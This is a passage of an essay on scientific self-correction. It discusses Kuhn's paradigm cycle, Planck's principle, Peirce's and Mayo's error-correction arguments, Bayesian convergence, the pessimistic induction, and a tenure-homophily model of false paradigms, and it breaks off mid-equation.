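# How and when science corrects its errors: Kuhn's paradigms, careers and institutions

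## What it means to say that science corrects itself

Science corrects itself when its ordinary practice replaces a wrong belief with a better one. Researchers repeat one another's experiments, criticise one another's papers and build on one another's results, which ought to expose a false claim at some point. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski thought science "essentially a self-correcting activity", and *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* uses this remark as the premise of a computer simulation. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, the philosopher Felipe Romero (2016) calls the idea the self-corrective thesis and defines it more exactly as the claim that, given enough time, the scientific method will expose false theories and arrive at ones closer to the truth.

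People who hold that science corrects itself accept that some of today's science is wrong. Their thesis is about what happens later, which makes it hard to test. If a critic points to an error that has stood for forty years, a defender can reply that forty years is not the long run. The defender can give the same reply after another forty years, so no uncorrected error can refute the thesis. If somebody does correct the error, the correction seems to support the thesis. The list of known errors is also skewed, since it includes only errors that somebody has noticed.

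John Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, describes the usual belief that replication will sooner or later expose whatever is wrong as an "eschatological promise". Replication means testing an earlier study's claim again with new or independent data. Ioannidis would rather ask what share of findings is correct at a given date. That share can fall even while the number of correct findings grows, if the number of wrong ones grows faster. Even if science tends towards perfect credibility in the end, its credibility may decline for long periods. He adds that nobody knows how far apart two dates must be before one can be 90 or 95 per cent sure of finding an improvement between them.

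The claim that science corrects itself can be tested if it includes a deadline, as in "Half the false findings in this field lose their standing within ten years." Testing it means measuring the time to correction, which runs from when good contrary evidence becomes available to when the community drops the error. This measurement matters for reform. *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research* includes the belief that science self-corrects because people who assume bad studies get found out anyway will resist reforms meant to find them. As *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* points out, somebody has to do the correcting, and it takes time and money.

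### Four things called correction

People use the word "correction" for at least four events: a scientist changes their mind, a community adopts a better theory, a false finding drops out of use, or a journal amends its record. A journal does this by issuing a correction notice or by retracting (formally withdrawing) a published paper.

An invented case shows that these can happen at very different times, or not at all. In 1990 a physiologist named Hart publishes a trial in which a plant extract lowers blood pressure, and explains the effect with a new theory of how the kidneys handle salt. In 1995 three larger trials find no effect, and their measurements contradict the salt theory too. Hart reads them, gives up both claims within a year and moves quietly to another subject. Other laboratories stop using the extract by 2000, but they keep the theory until 2015 because nobody has a better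 one. The journal never adds a warning to the 1990 paper. Counting from the 1995 trials, it is defensible to say that science corrected the error in one year, judging by Hart, in five, judging by use of the extract, in twenty, judging by the theory, or never, judging by the journal. The order could also have been different, with the journal retracting the paper in 1996 while Hart went on defending it and doctors went on prescribing the extract.

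The same distinction applies to real cases. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) separates individual self-correction, in which researchers publicly disown their own findings, from collective self-correction. It presents thirteen statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in something they had published. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, for instance, had reported that women preferred attractive make-up more strongly when their testosterone was high. A colleague who planned to use their open data in a workshop raised doubts about the statistical model. After checking for a couple of days, they found that the key effect was no longer significant and asked the journal to retract the article, so the change of mind and the change to the record came almost together.

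Christopher Chabris, in the same collection, disowns a 1992 experiment that seemed to show that the right half of the brain does more than the left when chess masters recognise positions. He and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding outlying trials and kept an uncommon one that suited the hypothesis. But Chabris says the claim may still be true. Scientists can give up a piece of evidence without replacing a wrong belief with a better one, so the number of withdrawn studies does not measure how many beliefs have been corrected.

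Disuse is probably the least visible of the four. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, interviewed 60 of the researchers who screen submissions for the journal *Science* and found two rival ideas of self-correction. "Formal" correction happens in the published literature and ends in an amended or retracted paper. "Organic" correction happens when people try to use a result, fail, tell their friends and move on. A geophysicist said that an unacceptable result "will just die out" as people stop citing it. An endocrinologist estimated that about half the findings his laboratory tried to build on did not work well enough to pursue, but he would not call them false. He guessed that perhaps 10 or 20 per cent would fail if his laboratory made a full effort. He could decide where to spend his laboratory's money without judging whether the original paper was right.

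One parasitologist distrusted a paper in his own area, repeated the experiment closely and failed to get the result. He challenged the paper formally by publishing the failure, which took two years, but the journal neither retracted nor corrected the original. He said he probably would not do it that way again.

The informal path can fail newcomers without the right friends, who may never hear of many failed attempts because publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones, keeps them out of print. A medical researcher told Peterson and Panofsky that when he was a postdoc in cancer genetics, a prolific rival beat him to every result. He concluded that he was incompetent, but the rival was faking the data. Peterson and Panofsky caution that their interviewees are elite scientists describing their own habits, and that what people say in interviews may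 not be what they do. Amending the published record does not guarantee that scientists will stop using a flawed paper either. According to *Is biomedical research self-correcting?*, they may go on citing retracted papers heavily, and seldom to criticise them.

### Kuhn's cycle

One sense in which science corrects itself is by replacing one theory with another, and this sense has the most developed account. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science goes through a repeating cycle. He had trained as a physicist before turning to history, and most of his cases come from physics, chemistry and astronomy.

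The cycle starts with a paradigm, Kuhn's term for the theories, methods and model solutions that a research community takes for granted. Before a field has one, rival schools argue over fundamentals and make little cumulative progress. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains, one school solves a shared problem so impressively that the others join it. Newton's *Principia* was such an achievement, supplying both laws and worked applications that later physicists could copy.

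The research that follows, which Kuhn calls normal science, solves problems within the paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn compares the researcher to a chess player who tries out moves on a given problem without testing the rules of chess. If the researcher fails, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the paradigm, as they would blame a carpenter rather than his tools.

An anomaly is a result that the accepted paradigm cannot explain. Noticing one requires a precise expectation. Kuhn illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards for very short times and included a few impossible ones, such as a red six of spades. At first people named the odd cards as ordinary ones, without hesitation. With longer exposures they grew uneasy, and then most of them suddenly saw what was wrong. A few never did, and even at forty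 times the average exposure needed to recognise normal cards, more than 10 per cent of the odd ones went unrecognised. Kuhn leaves open whether the experiment is more than a metaphor for scientific discovery.

Most anomalies cause no alarm. Kuhn gives no general rule for when one turns into a crisis, but he names circumstances that make it more likely. The anomaly may touch a basic law, hinder something practical (in Copernicus's day, the calendar), or have gone unsolved for a long time despite the efforts of good scientists. Leading scientists then turn to the problem and produce patches that conflict with one another, until practitioners can no longer say exactly what the paradigm is. In the months before Werner Heisenberg's new quantum mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics. A crisis may end because scientists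 solve the problem by normal science after all, or because the field leaves it for a later generation. Otherwise a rival paradigm appears and scientists fight over whether to accept it.

If the rival wins, the result is a revolution. On Kuhn's account, scientists never drop a paradigm by comparing it with nature alone; they compare two paradigms with nature and with each other. The new paradigm is often no better at first. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and early converts had to rely on its promise. A new paradigm may also fail to explain something the old one did. Phlogiston chemistry, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another, but Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry did not. Kuhn measured progress by problems solved and denied that it brought theories nearer to the truth.

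Kuhn wrote about large theories, but most scientific errors are much smaller. Something similar may happen with small errors too. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* deals with modest claims that a field treats as settled after one or two dozen studies. When such a claim is false, it soon conflicts with other accepted facts, and the conflicts accumulate until the field has to re-examine it.

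### Why scientists keep a theory that has anomalies

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a single reproducible anomaly is enough to reject a theory. Kuhn thought this standard would put an end to science, because every theory always fails to fit some of the facts, so scientists would have to reject them all. He also argued that scientists who reject a paradigm before they have another to replace it are giving up science, because without a paradigm they have no problems to work on and no methods to use.

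He also thought that stubbornness is useful. Scientists who gave up on a theory easily would pursue every stray result and never push the theory far enough to find where it fails. The detailed measurements that expose a deep fault come from people who expected the theory to hold.

Kuhn's best example is the moon's orbit. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took the idea seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been at fault and the law could stand. Astronomers showed the same patience with a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which disappeared only when Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

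The two cases show why any measure of time to correction is problematic. In both, there seemed to be a persistent gap between prediction and observation. One gap came from a mistake in applying the theory and the other from a fault in the theory itself, but scientists could tell which was which only afterwards. Deciding when "good contrary evidence" became available therefore depends partly on hindsight, and dating it too early makes scientists look unreasonably slow.

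Kuhn's argument refutes the idea that holding on to a troubled theory is irrational in itself, but it gives much less help in deciding when to let go. Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory, although few of his contemporaries hesitated for more than a decade. Kuhn says that Priestley was unreasonable to resist for so long, but that historians will find no point at which such resistance becomes illogical. This brings back the difficulty with "eventually", because no delay can count as a failure if there is no date by which an error must be corrected.

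### Planck's principle

Priestley's case suggests a gloomier account of how theories change. The physicist Max Planck wrote in *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers* (1949) that a new scientific truth does not win by convincing its opponents, "but rather because its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already familiar with it. This claim is known as Planck's principle.

The remark came out of an old grievance. As a young man, Planck had argued that nothing can completely reverse the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one. The energetics school, whose leaders included Wilhelm Ostwald, held that this flow is just like the sinking of a weight to a lower height. Planck thought he had a conclusive proof against them, but nobody listened. He called it one of the most painful experiences of his scientific life.

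Planck's side did win, but his own account doesn't fit the principle well. He credits the victory to Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory, which showed irreversibility to be a property of the processes in a gas, and he calls his own contribution superfluous. So as he tells it, a different and better argument won. Planck himself had been wrong about atoms. According to Physics World's *Max Planck the reluctant revolutionary*, he predicted in 1882 that physics would finally have to give them up, and his opposition waned later in his life. His principle is also milder in German than in English. The German text at Today in Science History includes the verb *pflegt*, which means that a new truth does not *usually* prevail by persuasion, so Planck was describing a tendency, which he inferred from one dispute.

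Kuhn quotes Planck's sentence next to a passage in which Darwin expects little from experienced naturalists and places his hopes in the young. Kuhn argues that lifelong opposition to a new paradigm breaks no scientific rule, because there is no strict proof between paradigms. Readers had usually taken such remarks to mean that scientists, being human, cannot admit a mistake even in the face of proof. Kuhn also disagrees with Planck about how often scientists change their minds. He says most "can be reached in one way or another", a few at a time, until only some elderly hold-outs remain. On this account, the change happens mostly through persuasion and is completed when the hold-outs die. Researchers have since tested this claim against the ages and deaths of real scientists.

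### What to ask of the evidence

Three questions apply to every argument, model, history or statistic about self-correction in science. The first is whether correction happens, and whether it changes a mind, a theory, a common practice or the published record. The second is how long it takes once good contrary evidence is available. The third is how it happens, which matters most to anyone who wants to shorten the delay. If evidence persuades opponents, better experiments should speed up correction. If a field changes only as its older members leave, better experiments will help mainly by influencing younger scientists, and much will depend on who gets hired.

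## Philosophical arguments about whether the method must reach the truth

The best-known argument that science must correct its errors comes from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who trained as a chemist and worked as a scientist for nearly thirty years. Peirce granted that a scientific conclusion may be wrong at any stage of an investigation, but he thought the method was justified because "the further application of the same method must correct the error". The philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005) treats this claim as the core of his view.

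The argument is easiest to accept when the question is about a proportion. Suppose 60 per cent of the beans in a large bag are white, and somebody estimates the share by drawing beans at random. The estimate is typically off by about 10 percentage points after 25 draws, about 5 after 100, and about 1 after 2,500. Someone who starts with a bad estimate can correct it by drawing more beans, and statisticians can calculate how fast the error shrinks.

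*Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)* (Bakalis, 2010) traces how Peirce broadened his claim about self-correction. At first he credited only induction, by which he meant testing hypotheses by experience, with the power to correct itself. By 1898 he was extending that power to "inquiry of every type". From 1903 he held that correction requires abduction to propose a hypothesis, deduction to work out its predictions, and induction to test them.

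Peirce also defined the truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates will finally agree. This makes his argument look stronger than it is. If the truth is defined as wherever inquiry ends, inquiry must end at the truth, but we cannot infer from this how wrong scientists are now or how long they will stay wrong. Bakalis thinks this part of his philosophy is shaky and defends self-correction without it.

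Peirce had a stronger argument about errors in data. He said that someone who draws up a table of mortality from a census will soon discover that the figures are badly wrong. Far more men give their age as 21 than as 20, although people who misreport their age usually prefer round numbers. Young men are evidently claiming to be older than they are. The investigator can then estimate how many of the 21-year-olds are really 20, and his corrected table will be more accurate than the answers he started from. Peirce knew the same thing from astronomy, where a star's catalogue position is more accurate than any of the observations behind it. The investigator can find such errors in the figures he already has, without waiting for the long run.

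### Laudan's objection and Mayo's reply

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that Peirce's argument worked for the bag of beans and little else. *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* places Peirce at the end of a nineteenth-century tradition that tried to show that science corrects its theories. To do so, science must refute a false theory if it goes on long enough, and have a way of finding a replacement that is closer to the truth. A weaker version of the thesis, which Mayo mentions in a note, requires only that scientists be able to tell whether a given rival is closer to the truth than the theory they have refuted.

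When someone estimates the mix of beans in a bag by drawing samples, the draws that show the old estimate to be wrong also supply the new one. But evidence against a theory about causes may not supply a better theory. Suppose a doctor in 1850 believes that bad air from marshes causes malaria, and careful records show that people who breathe marsh air all winter stay healthy. The records count against the theory, but the doctor could study them for years without thinking of a parasite that mosquitoes carry.

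Mayo (2010) states the same difficulty, that even a sound refutation does not point to a better hypothesis. She still thinks Peirce was right, and in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) she set out to revive his doctrine by tying it to modern statistics. Her central idea is the severe test, which a hypothesis passes if the results fit it and if the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the hypothesis been false.

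One of her examples is a large trial that randomly assigns women to hormone replacement therapy or to no therapy. More of the treated women get breast cancer, and a difference that large would arise by chance in only one such trial in a thousand. The claim that the therapy raises the risk has passed a test with a severity of 0.999. If the result was a fluke, researchers who repeat the trial will rarely get it again, and so will discover the error. The "long run" in this argument consists of imagined repetitions of the same trial, which describe how reliable the test is. Researchers don't have to carry them out before drawing a conclusion.

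Severity depends on how the researchers got the result. Suppose they look through 20 measures of health, pick the one on which the treated women did best, and report it as significant at the 5 per cent level. If the therapy does nothing and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 will reach significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. As Mayo points out, the severity is then only 0.36, although a reader who sees only the reported comparison would think it was 0.95.

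This is a good reply for particular errors. A researcher who rules out chance, a faulty instrument or a biased sample has learned something definite and has fewer places left to look. It doesn't fully meet Laudan's demand, since no severe test will produce the germ theory of disease. It is also hard to apply to very general theories, because "had the hypothesis been false" then covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, whose predictions nobody can calculate. The reply also depends on somebody carrying out the tests. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, connects the failed replications of recent years with a minimal rule of evidence, that a claim has not passed a severe test if researchers have done little or nothing that would have refuted it.

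### The Bayesian argument

Peirce and Mayo decline to attach probabilities to scientific hypotheses. Peirce thought this would make sense only "if universes were as plenty as blackberries", so that one could count how many contained atoms. Bayesians instead treat a probability as a degree of confidence, and they have their own argument that inquirers must reach the truth.

It starts from a rule for changing one's mind. Before an experiment, a scientist gives a theory certain odds against its rival. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is if the theory is true with how probable it is if the rival is true. The scientist multiplies the two:

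odds after the experiment = odds before × likelihood ratio

A sceptic who gives the true theory a probability of 1 per cent puts its odds at 1 to 99. If each experiment's result is three times as probable on the true theory as on its rival, the odds triple every time. The sceptic's probability rises to 3, 8, 21, 45, 71, 88 and, after the seventh experiment, 96 per cent. The third to sixth experiments take it from 8 to 88 per cent. The sceptic follows the same rule throughout, but might seem to a colleague to be immovable at first and then to convert suddenly.

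A much more stubborn sceptic, who starts at one in a million, does not take much longer and passes 95 per cent after 16 experiments. Weak evidence causes far more delay. If each result favours the true theory by only 1.05 to 1, the original sceptic needs 155 experiments, which at one a year would take longer than any career. And if the original experiments stop after the fourth, the sceptic stays at 45 per cent.

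Real results sometimes favour the false theory. Suppose an experiment comes out positive 75 per cent of the time if the theory is true and 25 per cent of the time if its rival is. A positive result multiplies the odds by three and a negative one divides them by three. If the theory is true, negative results cancel some of the positive ones, so the sceptic needs 14 experiments on average instead of seven. But if independent experiments continue indefinitely, and the results have different probabilities under the two theories, the probability of the true theory will almost certainly approach 100 per cent, whatever it was at the start, unless it was zero.

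This theorem is valid, but its assumptions are demanding. It requires scientists to share their likelihoods, which means agreeing on how probable each result is under each theory. Two scientists might both give a theory a 50 per cent chance at first, but one reads every result as favouring it by 3 to 1, while the other reads the same results as favouring its rival by 3 to 1. After seven results, the first is 99.95 per cent sure that the theory is true and the second is 99.95 per cent sure that it is false. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and more data will increase their disagreement.

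The true theory also has to be among the candidates. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but a statistician considers only two theories, that it lands heads 50 per cent of the time and that it does so 90 per cent of the time. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds in favour of 50 per cent have grown more than a trillionfold. The statistician is now practically certain of the 50 per cent theory, which is false, and will become more certain with every further batch of tosses.

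Finally, the evidence has to keep coming, which requires continued funding and scientists who want to do the experiments. A community that has made up its mind has little reason to fund or run more of them.

### Kuhn on how scientists choose

Kuhn's work gives reasons to doubt that scientists on the two sides of a revolution assign the same likelihoods. A Slate Star Codex review of his book uses stellar parallax as an example. If the earth travels round the sun, the stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for the shift and did not find it, which seemed to favour Ptolemy's stationary earth. The Copernicans replied that the stars must be extremely far away, in which case their theory also predicted no visible shift. They were right, but at the time their reply looked much like the patches Ptolemy's followers had used to keep his system going.

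In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn listed five features that scientists look for in a theory. It should be accurate, simple, and consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should also have broad scope, explaining more than the facts it was built for, and be fruitful, leading to new discoveries. Kuhn thought that these standards hold in all of science, but that they are vague and often conflict. Copernicus's system gave a simpler explanation of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but it did not make the calculations easier, and it contradicted the physics of the day. Two scientists who accept all five standards can therefore weigh them differently and choose different theories. Kuhn called the standards values because they influence a choice without dictating it.

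In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan argues against philosophers and sociologists who have drawn conclusions such as that the rules of science settle hardly anything. Rules that leave some choices open may still exclude many others. Kuhn's five vague values would not have settled what an astronomer in 1550 should believe, but they were eventually enough to rule out Ptolemy's system.

Kuhn's most controversial idea was incommensurability, which means the lack of a common measure. He argued that rival paradigms differ in what their words mean and in what counts as a problem. Lavoisier could explain why some substances gain weight when heated, and chemists now think of this as a triumph over the phlogiston theory. But Kuhn points out that most seventeenth-century chemists saw nothing to explain, because heating could alter a substance's colour and texture and they saw no reason why it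 shouldn't alter its weight too. The explanation became a point in Lavoisier's favour only as chemists came to treat weight as the measure of the amount of matter.

Karl Popper replied that this treats a difficulty as an impossibility. People grow up inside a framework of ideas, he said, but they can break out of it, just as they can learn a foreign language and compare it with their own. Many chemists of Lavoisier's generation had been trained in the phlogiston theory and broke out of it. Popper's reply is convincing against the strongest form of incommensurability, which holds that the two sides cannot understand each other at all. It gives less reason to think that people who understand each other will agree on how strong the evidence is.

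### Is a better theory a truer one?

Kuhn thought that nature limits what scientists can believe. In a reply to his critics he wrote that "nature cannot be forced into an arbitrary set of conceptual boxes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems. To explain how science could progress without getting nearer to the truth, he compared it to evolution, in which organisms become better adapted to their surroundings without approaching any ideal organism. He later denied that being "nearer to the truth" makes any sense.

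Popper defined a theory as closer to the truth than its predecessor if it adds true consequences without adding false ones, or sheds false consequences without losing true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Suppose a new theory has a true consequence T that the old one lacked. If the new theory is false, it also has some false consequence F. The statement "T and F" is then a false consequence of the new theory but not of the old one, since the old one would otherwise imply T. So a false theory cannot add true consequences without also adding false ones. A similar proof shows that it cannot shed false consequences without losing true ones.

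Philosophers have since proposed other definitions, but none has won general agreement. Everybody knows what it means for one estimate of the distance to the sun to be closer to the truth than another, but it is much less clear what it means for one false theory of matter to be closer. Replacing a false theory with a closer one is the sort of correction that Laudan found missing in Peirce.

Laudan thought that science could do without the idea that theories get closer to the truth. In *Philosophy of Progress*, he argues that a later theory is an advance if it solves more of the important problems than its predecessor, and that scientists can compare the evidence for two theories without assuming that either is close to the truth. He and Kuhn both think that science improves, but deny that it is improving toward a known end point.

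### Whether dogmatism is useful

Popper disliked Kuhn's picture of normal science even more than incommensurability. He wrote that the normal scientist "has been badly taught" and is a victim of indoctrination, and that a science of such people would endanger civilisation. His colleague John Watkins said that Kuhn had described scientists as a religious community. In *Normal Science*, Schindler reviews these attacks and shows that later philosophers kept the description but dropped the complaint. Many textbooks now present Kuhn as saying that scientists are dogmatic and that this is good.

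The case for dogmatism starts from Kuhn's point that a theory needs patient defenders if anyone is to find out where it fails. Their work is tedious, and nobody would spend ten years on it unless they were sure the theory was basically right. Popper conceded much of this. He wrote that the dogmatic scientist has an important role, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are.

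Schindler thinks this defence gets both Kuhn and science wrong. Kuhn never applied the word "dogmatic" to normal science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He did publish a paper in 1963 called *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research*, but Schindler argues that the passages where Kuhn seems to praise dogma are about training students. According to Schindler, working scientists stay with a paradigm because it has succeeded and they have no better one. They tolerate its anomalies for practical reasons, since no theory is free of them.

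The two explanations predict the same behaviour until a better theory appears, when a scientist who stayed for Schindler's reasons should switch to it and a dogmatist will not. Whether dogmatism is useful also depends on how many scientists are dogmatic and what posts they hold. A few stubborn researchers can keep a promising theory from being abandoned, but if they edit the journals and award the grants, they can prevent others from testing the alternatives. Kuhn thought it healthy for scientists to weigh his five values differently, since a community spreads its risks when some members adopt a new theory early and others late. Mathematical models can show how many stubborn members such a community can tolerate.

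Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked with Popper, wanted a rule that would allow scientists some patience with a troubled theory, but not unlimited patience. He accused Kuhn of reducing theory change to "mob psychology". He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Scientists in a programme protect a hard core of assumptions and adjust the rest when they meet anomalies. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain facts that others have already found. Rational Realm's *The Justification of Evaluative Standards* summarises his view that a new programme should replace an old one when it explains the old one's successes and also predicts new facts that experiments confirm.

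Lakatos's standard improves on telling scientists to be patient, because it gives them something to check. But Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme may recover, and that a scientist may reasonably stay with it if honest about its poor record. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic, replied that a standard without a time limit does not rule anything out.

### Successful theories that turned out false

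Many philosophers, known as scientific realists, believe that science approaches the truth. Their favourite argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Laudan attacks the realist claims that the theories of mature sciences are typically close to the truth and that newer ones are closer than older ones. He lists theories that were successful in their day but have since been rejected, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether that was supposed to carry light. If so many successful theories were false, success is poor evidence of truth, and today's theories may well turn out to be false too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

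The pessimistic induction comes in more than one form, as Oseroff (2017) explains. One form predicts that most current theories will be rejected. This prediction needs a representative sample of past theories, and Laudan's list is not one. Ludwig Fahrbach has argued that science has grown so fast that its early history is a bad guide. If the amount of research doubles every twenty years, seven-eighths of all research dates from the last sixty, and most of Laudan's examples are much older than that. Lipton explains in *Tracking Track Records*, while discussing Hume, that any argument from a track record is itself an induction, so a pessimist who uses the record of science to forecast its failure must trust induction at least that far.

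Laudan's examples are more damaging as an objection to the argument from miracles, because that objection needs only a few theories that were clearly successful and clearly false. Realists answer that his standard for success is too low, and that a theory should count as successful only if it predicts something new and surprising. This removes most of the theories on his list, but not the ether theory of light. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory, which its supporters understood as a theory of waves in the ether, implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. The prediction seemed absurd, but François Arago tested it and found the spot.

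Realists usually answer this case by saying that the useful part of Fresnel's theory survived. John Worrall pointed out that Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although physicists later gave up the ether. Perhaps scientists should believe only the parts of a theory that its success depends on, but those parts are much easier to identify in hindsight. Maxwell himself had no doubt that the ether existed. McAllister, in *Scientific Realism and the Criteria for Theory-Choice*, argues instead that scientists can value a theory highly even if it is not close to the truth, so a realist need not be surprised by phlogiston. This saves realism from contradiction, but it leaves open whether today's standards for valuing theories are any better.

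Laudan's list counts less against the claim that science corrects itself than it seems to, because every theory on it is an error that scientists found and dropped. The list is evidence that the corrections are not finished, but it gives little support to the idea that errors last forever.

Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), shifted attention from false theories to the scientists who believed them. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals. This reasoning is sound only if they have thought of all the serious rivals, and Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so. When Charles Darwin tried to explain heredity, he supposed that the parts of a parent's body send out tiny particles that produce similar parts in the offspring. He did not seriously consider the best explanation, that parent and child resemble each other because both grew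 from the same inherited material, although the evidence he had supported it too.

Real scientific communities can face the same problem as in the case of the 60 per cent coin. More evidence doesn't help a community find a theory that is not on its list, unless it makes the listed theories look so bad that somebody tries to think of another. Realists reply that there are now far more scientists, with far better instruments, and that they explore more possibilities than the few gentlemen who did science in Victorian times. Stanford has answered that modern science may be worse in this respect, because researchers who depend on grants and peer review have reasons to avoid strange ideas. Neither side can count the theories that nobody has thought of. But on both views the outcome depends on how society organises science, which no rule of inference can settle.

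### Rules for stubborn people

Scientists may weigh evidence differently and cling to their theories, but science still works much better than other ways of arguing. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens credits a rule about what may appear in an official scientific argument. This "iron rule" requires scientists to settle their disputes by empirical tests. They may not appeal in their papers to beauty, religion or philosophical principle, whatever they think in private. In an essay on the same subject, Strevens calls this a "highly strategic irrationality". It is irrational because it excludes considerations that may be relevant, and a perfectly reasonable person would use everything relevant.

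The strategy works by letting scientists win disputes only with measurements. A physicist who is sure of a theory because it is beautiful cannot publish its beauty as an argument and has to measure something, as do the physicist's opponents. Both sides produce measurements so detailed and tedious that no one would otherwise have bothered with them. Strevens accepts that scientists interpret results subjectively, but thinks that their disagreements narrow as the measurements accumulate. In Bayesian terms, the iron rule ensures that evidence keeps coming.

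Strevens's iron rule governs what scientists write in journals, but not whom they hire, which grants they approve or which experiments they consider worth doing. Private opinions about beauty and plausibility can have a large effect on those decisions. A community could obey the rule in every published sentence and still deny an unpopular theory's supporters the money to test it, so Strevens's account is most persuasive where both sides have laboratories.

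Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, had offered a similar account in two blog posts of May 2008. In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, he argued that science requires overwhelming experimental evidence because scientists cannot be relied on to reason well. In his view, scientists want to be proved right, and their one respectable way to achieve this is to make a new prediction and test it. If the prediction succeeds and others replicate the result, they win. He held that this arrangement still works, though less well, when some scientists play politics or manipulate their statistics.

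Yudkowsky was less complimentary a week later in *Faster Than Science*, where he joked that, if Planck was right, the power of science to find the truth "ultimately rests on the good taste of grad students". He compares real scientists with ideal Bayesian reasoners and finds the scientists very wasteful. Whenever prejudice or conformity moves them away from the truth, they need extra evidence to get back to where they were. Some debates go on for decades after the evidence should have settled them, because one side is powerful enough to keep asking for more.

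He also thought that the usual picture of science leaves out most of the work. Suppose the right answer is one of about four billion equations, the number that 32 binary digits can specify, all equally probable at the start. If each result favours the right equation by 3 to 1, raising its probability to 10 per cent takes 19 results, and raising it from 10 to 90 per cent takes only four more. A scientist who proposes the right equation for testing must therefore have done most of the reasoning already, somehow, and may for a while have good reason to believe something that science as a whole has not yet confirmed. The scientists Stanford describes also get stuck at the stage of proposing the right hypothesis, before anybody has an experiment to run.

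The arithmetic is right, and it explains why a good theorist can be years ahead of the field, but others can't use it to decide which theorists to trust. Yudkowsky's main example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he thinks physicists should have accepted long ago, and many physicists still disagree with him. People who are confident ahead of the evidence include future Nobel laureates and a much larger number of cranks, and all of them can give reasons. To show that a community could safely move faster, Yudkowsky would have to count how often such people were wrong as well as how often they were right, and he doesn't. He does show that opponents in positions of power cause avoidable delay when they keep demanding more evidence.

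## Mathematical models of how a false theory survives or dies

Philosophers disagree about how much harm stubborn or biased scientists do, partly because they seldom say how stubborn or how biased. Anyone who builds a mathematical model has to specify this as a number. The modeller also decides which theory is true, which nobody can do for real science, and can therefore check whether an imaginary community finds it. A model can show that a mechanism is strong enough to keep a false theory alive, but showing that it did so in a real field would require measuring the numbers that the modeller assumed.

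### Hiring people who agree

The economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, imagine a field with two competing theories. One describes the world better than the other, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists, who hold permanent posts, train students, and the students take over their adviser's theory and keep it for life. When a student comes up for tenure, one tenured scientist, picked at random, decides the case. Successful candidates train students of their own, and the others leave the field. The model has four main quantities:

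- α is the chance that an unbiased evaluator denies tenure to a follower of the better theory.
- β is the chance that an unbiased evaluator grants tenure to a follower of the worse theory.
- ε is the strength of the evaluators' bias towards their own side.
- σ is the share of tenured scientists who follow the better theory.

A better theory tends to produce better research, so α is smaller than 1 − β, the chance that an unbiased evaluator rejects a follower of the worse theory. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the power of the field, by analogy with the power of a statistical test, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. A field has low power if its data cannot separate good theories from bad ones, or if good data exist but evaluators ignore them, as Akerlof and Michaillat think doctors did when they kept bleeding patients.

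The bias in the model is homophily, the tendency to favour people who share one's own views. An evaluator denies tenure to a follower of the better theory with probability (1 − ε)α if the two agree and (1 + ε)α if they disagree. An evaluator grants tenure to a follower of the worse theory with probability (1 + ε)β if they agree and (1 − ε)β if they disagree. Every candidate has a chance σ of meeting an evaluator who follows the better theory, which gives these averages:

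failure rate of the better theory's candidates = α[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

success rate of the worse theory's candidates = β[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

Suppose each tenured scientist trains λ candidates a year, and a fraction δ of tenured scientists retire each year. Each side then grows at λ times its candidates' success rate, minus δ. The share σ changes at a rate of σ(1 − σ) times the difference between the two growth rates:

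dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ) × {1 − (α + β)[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]}

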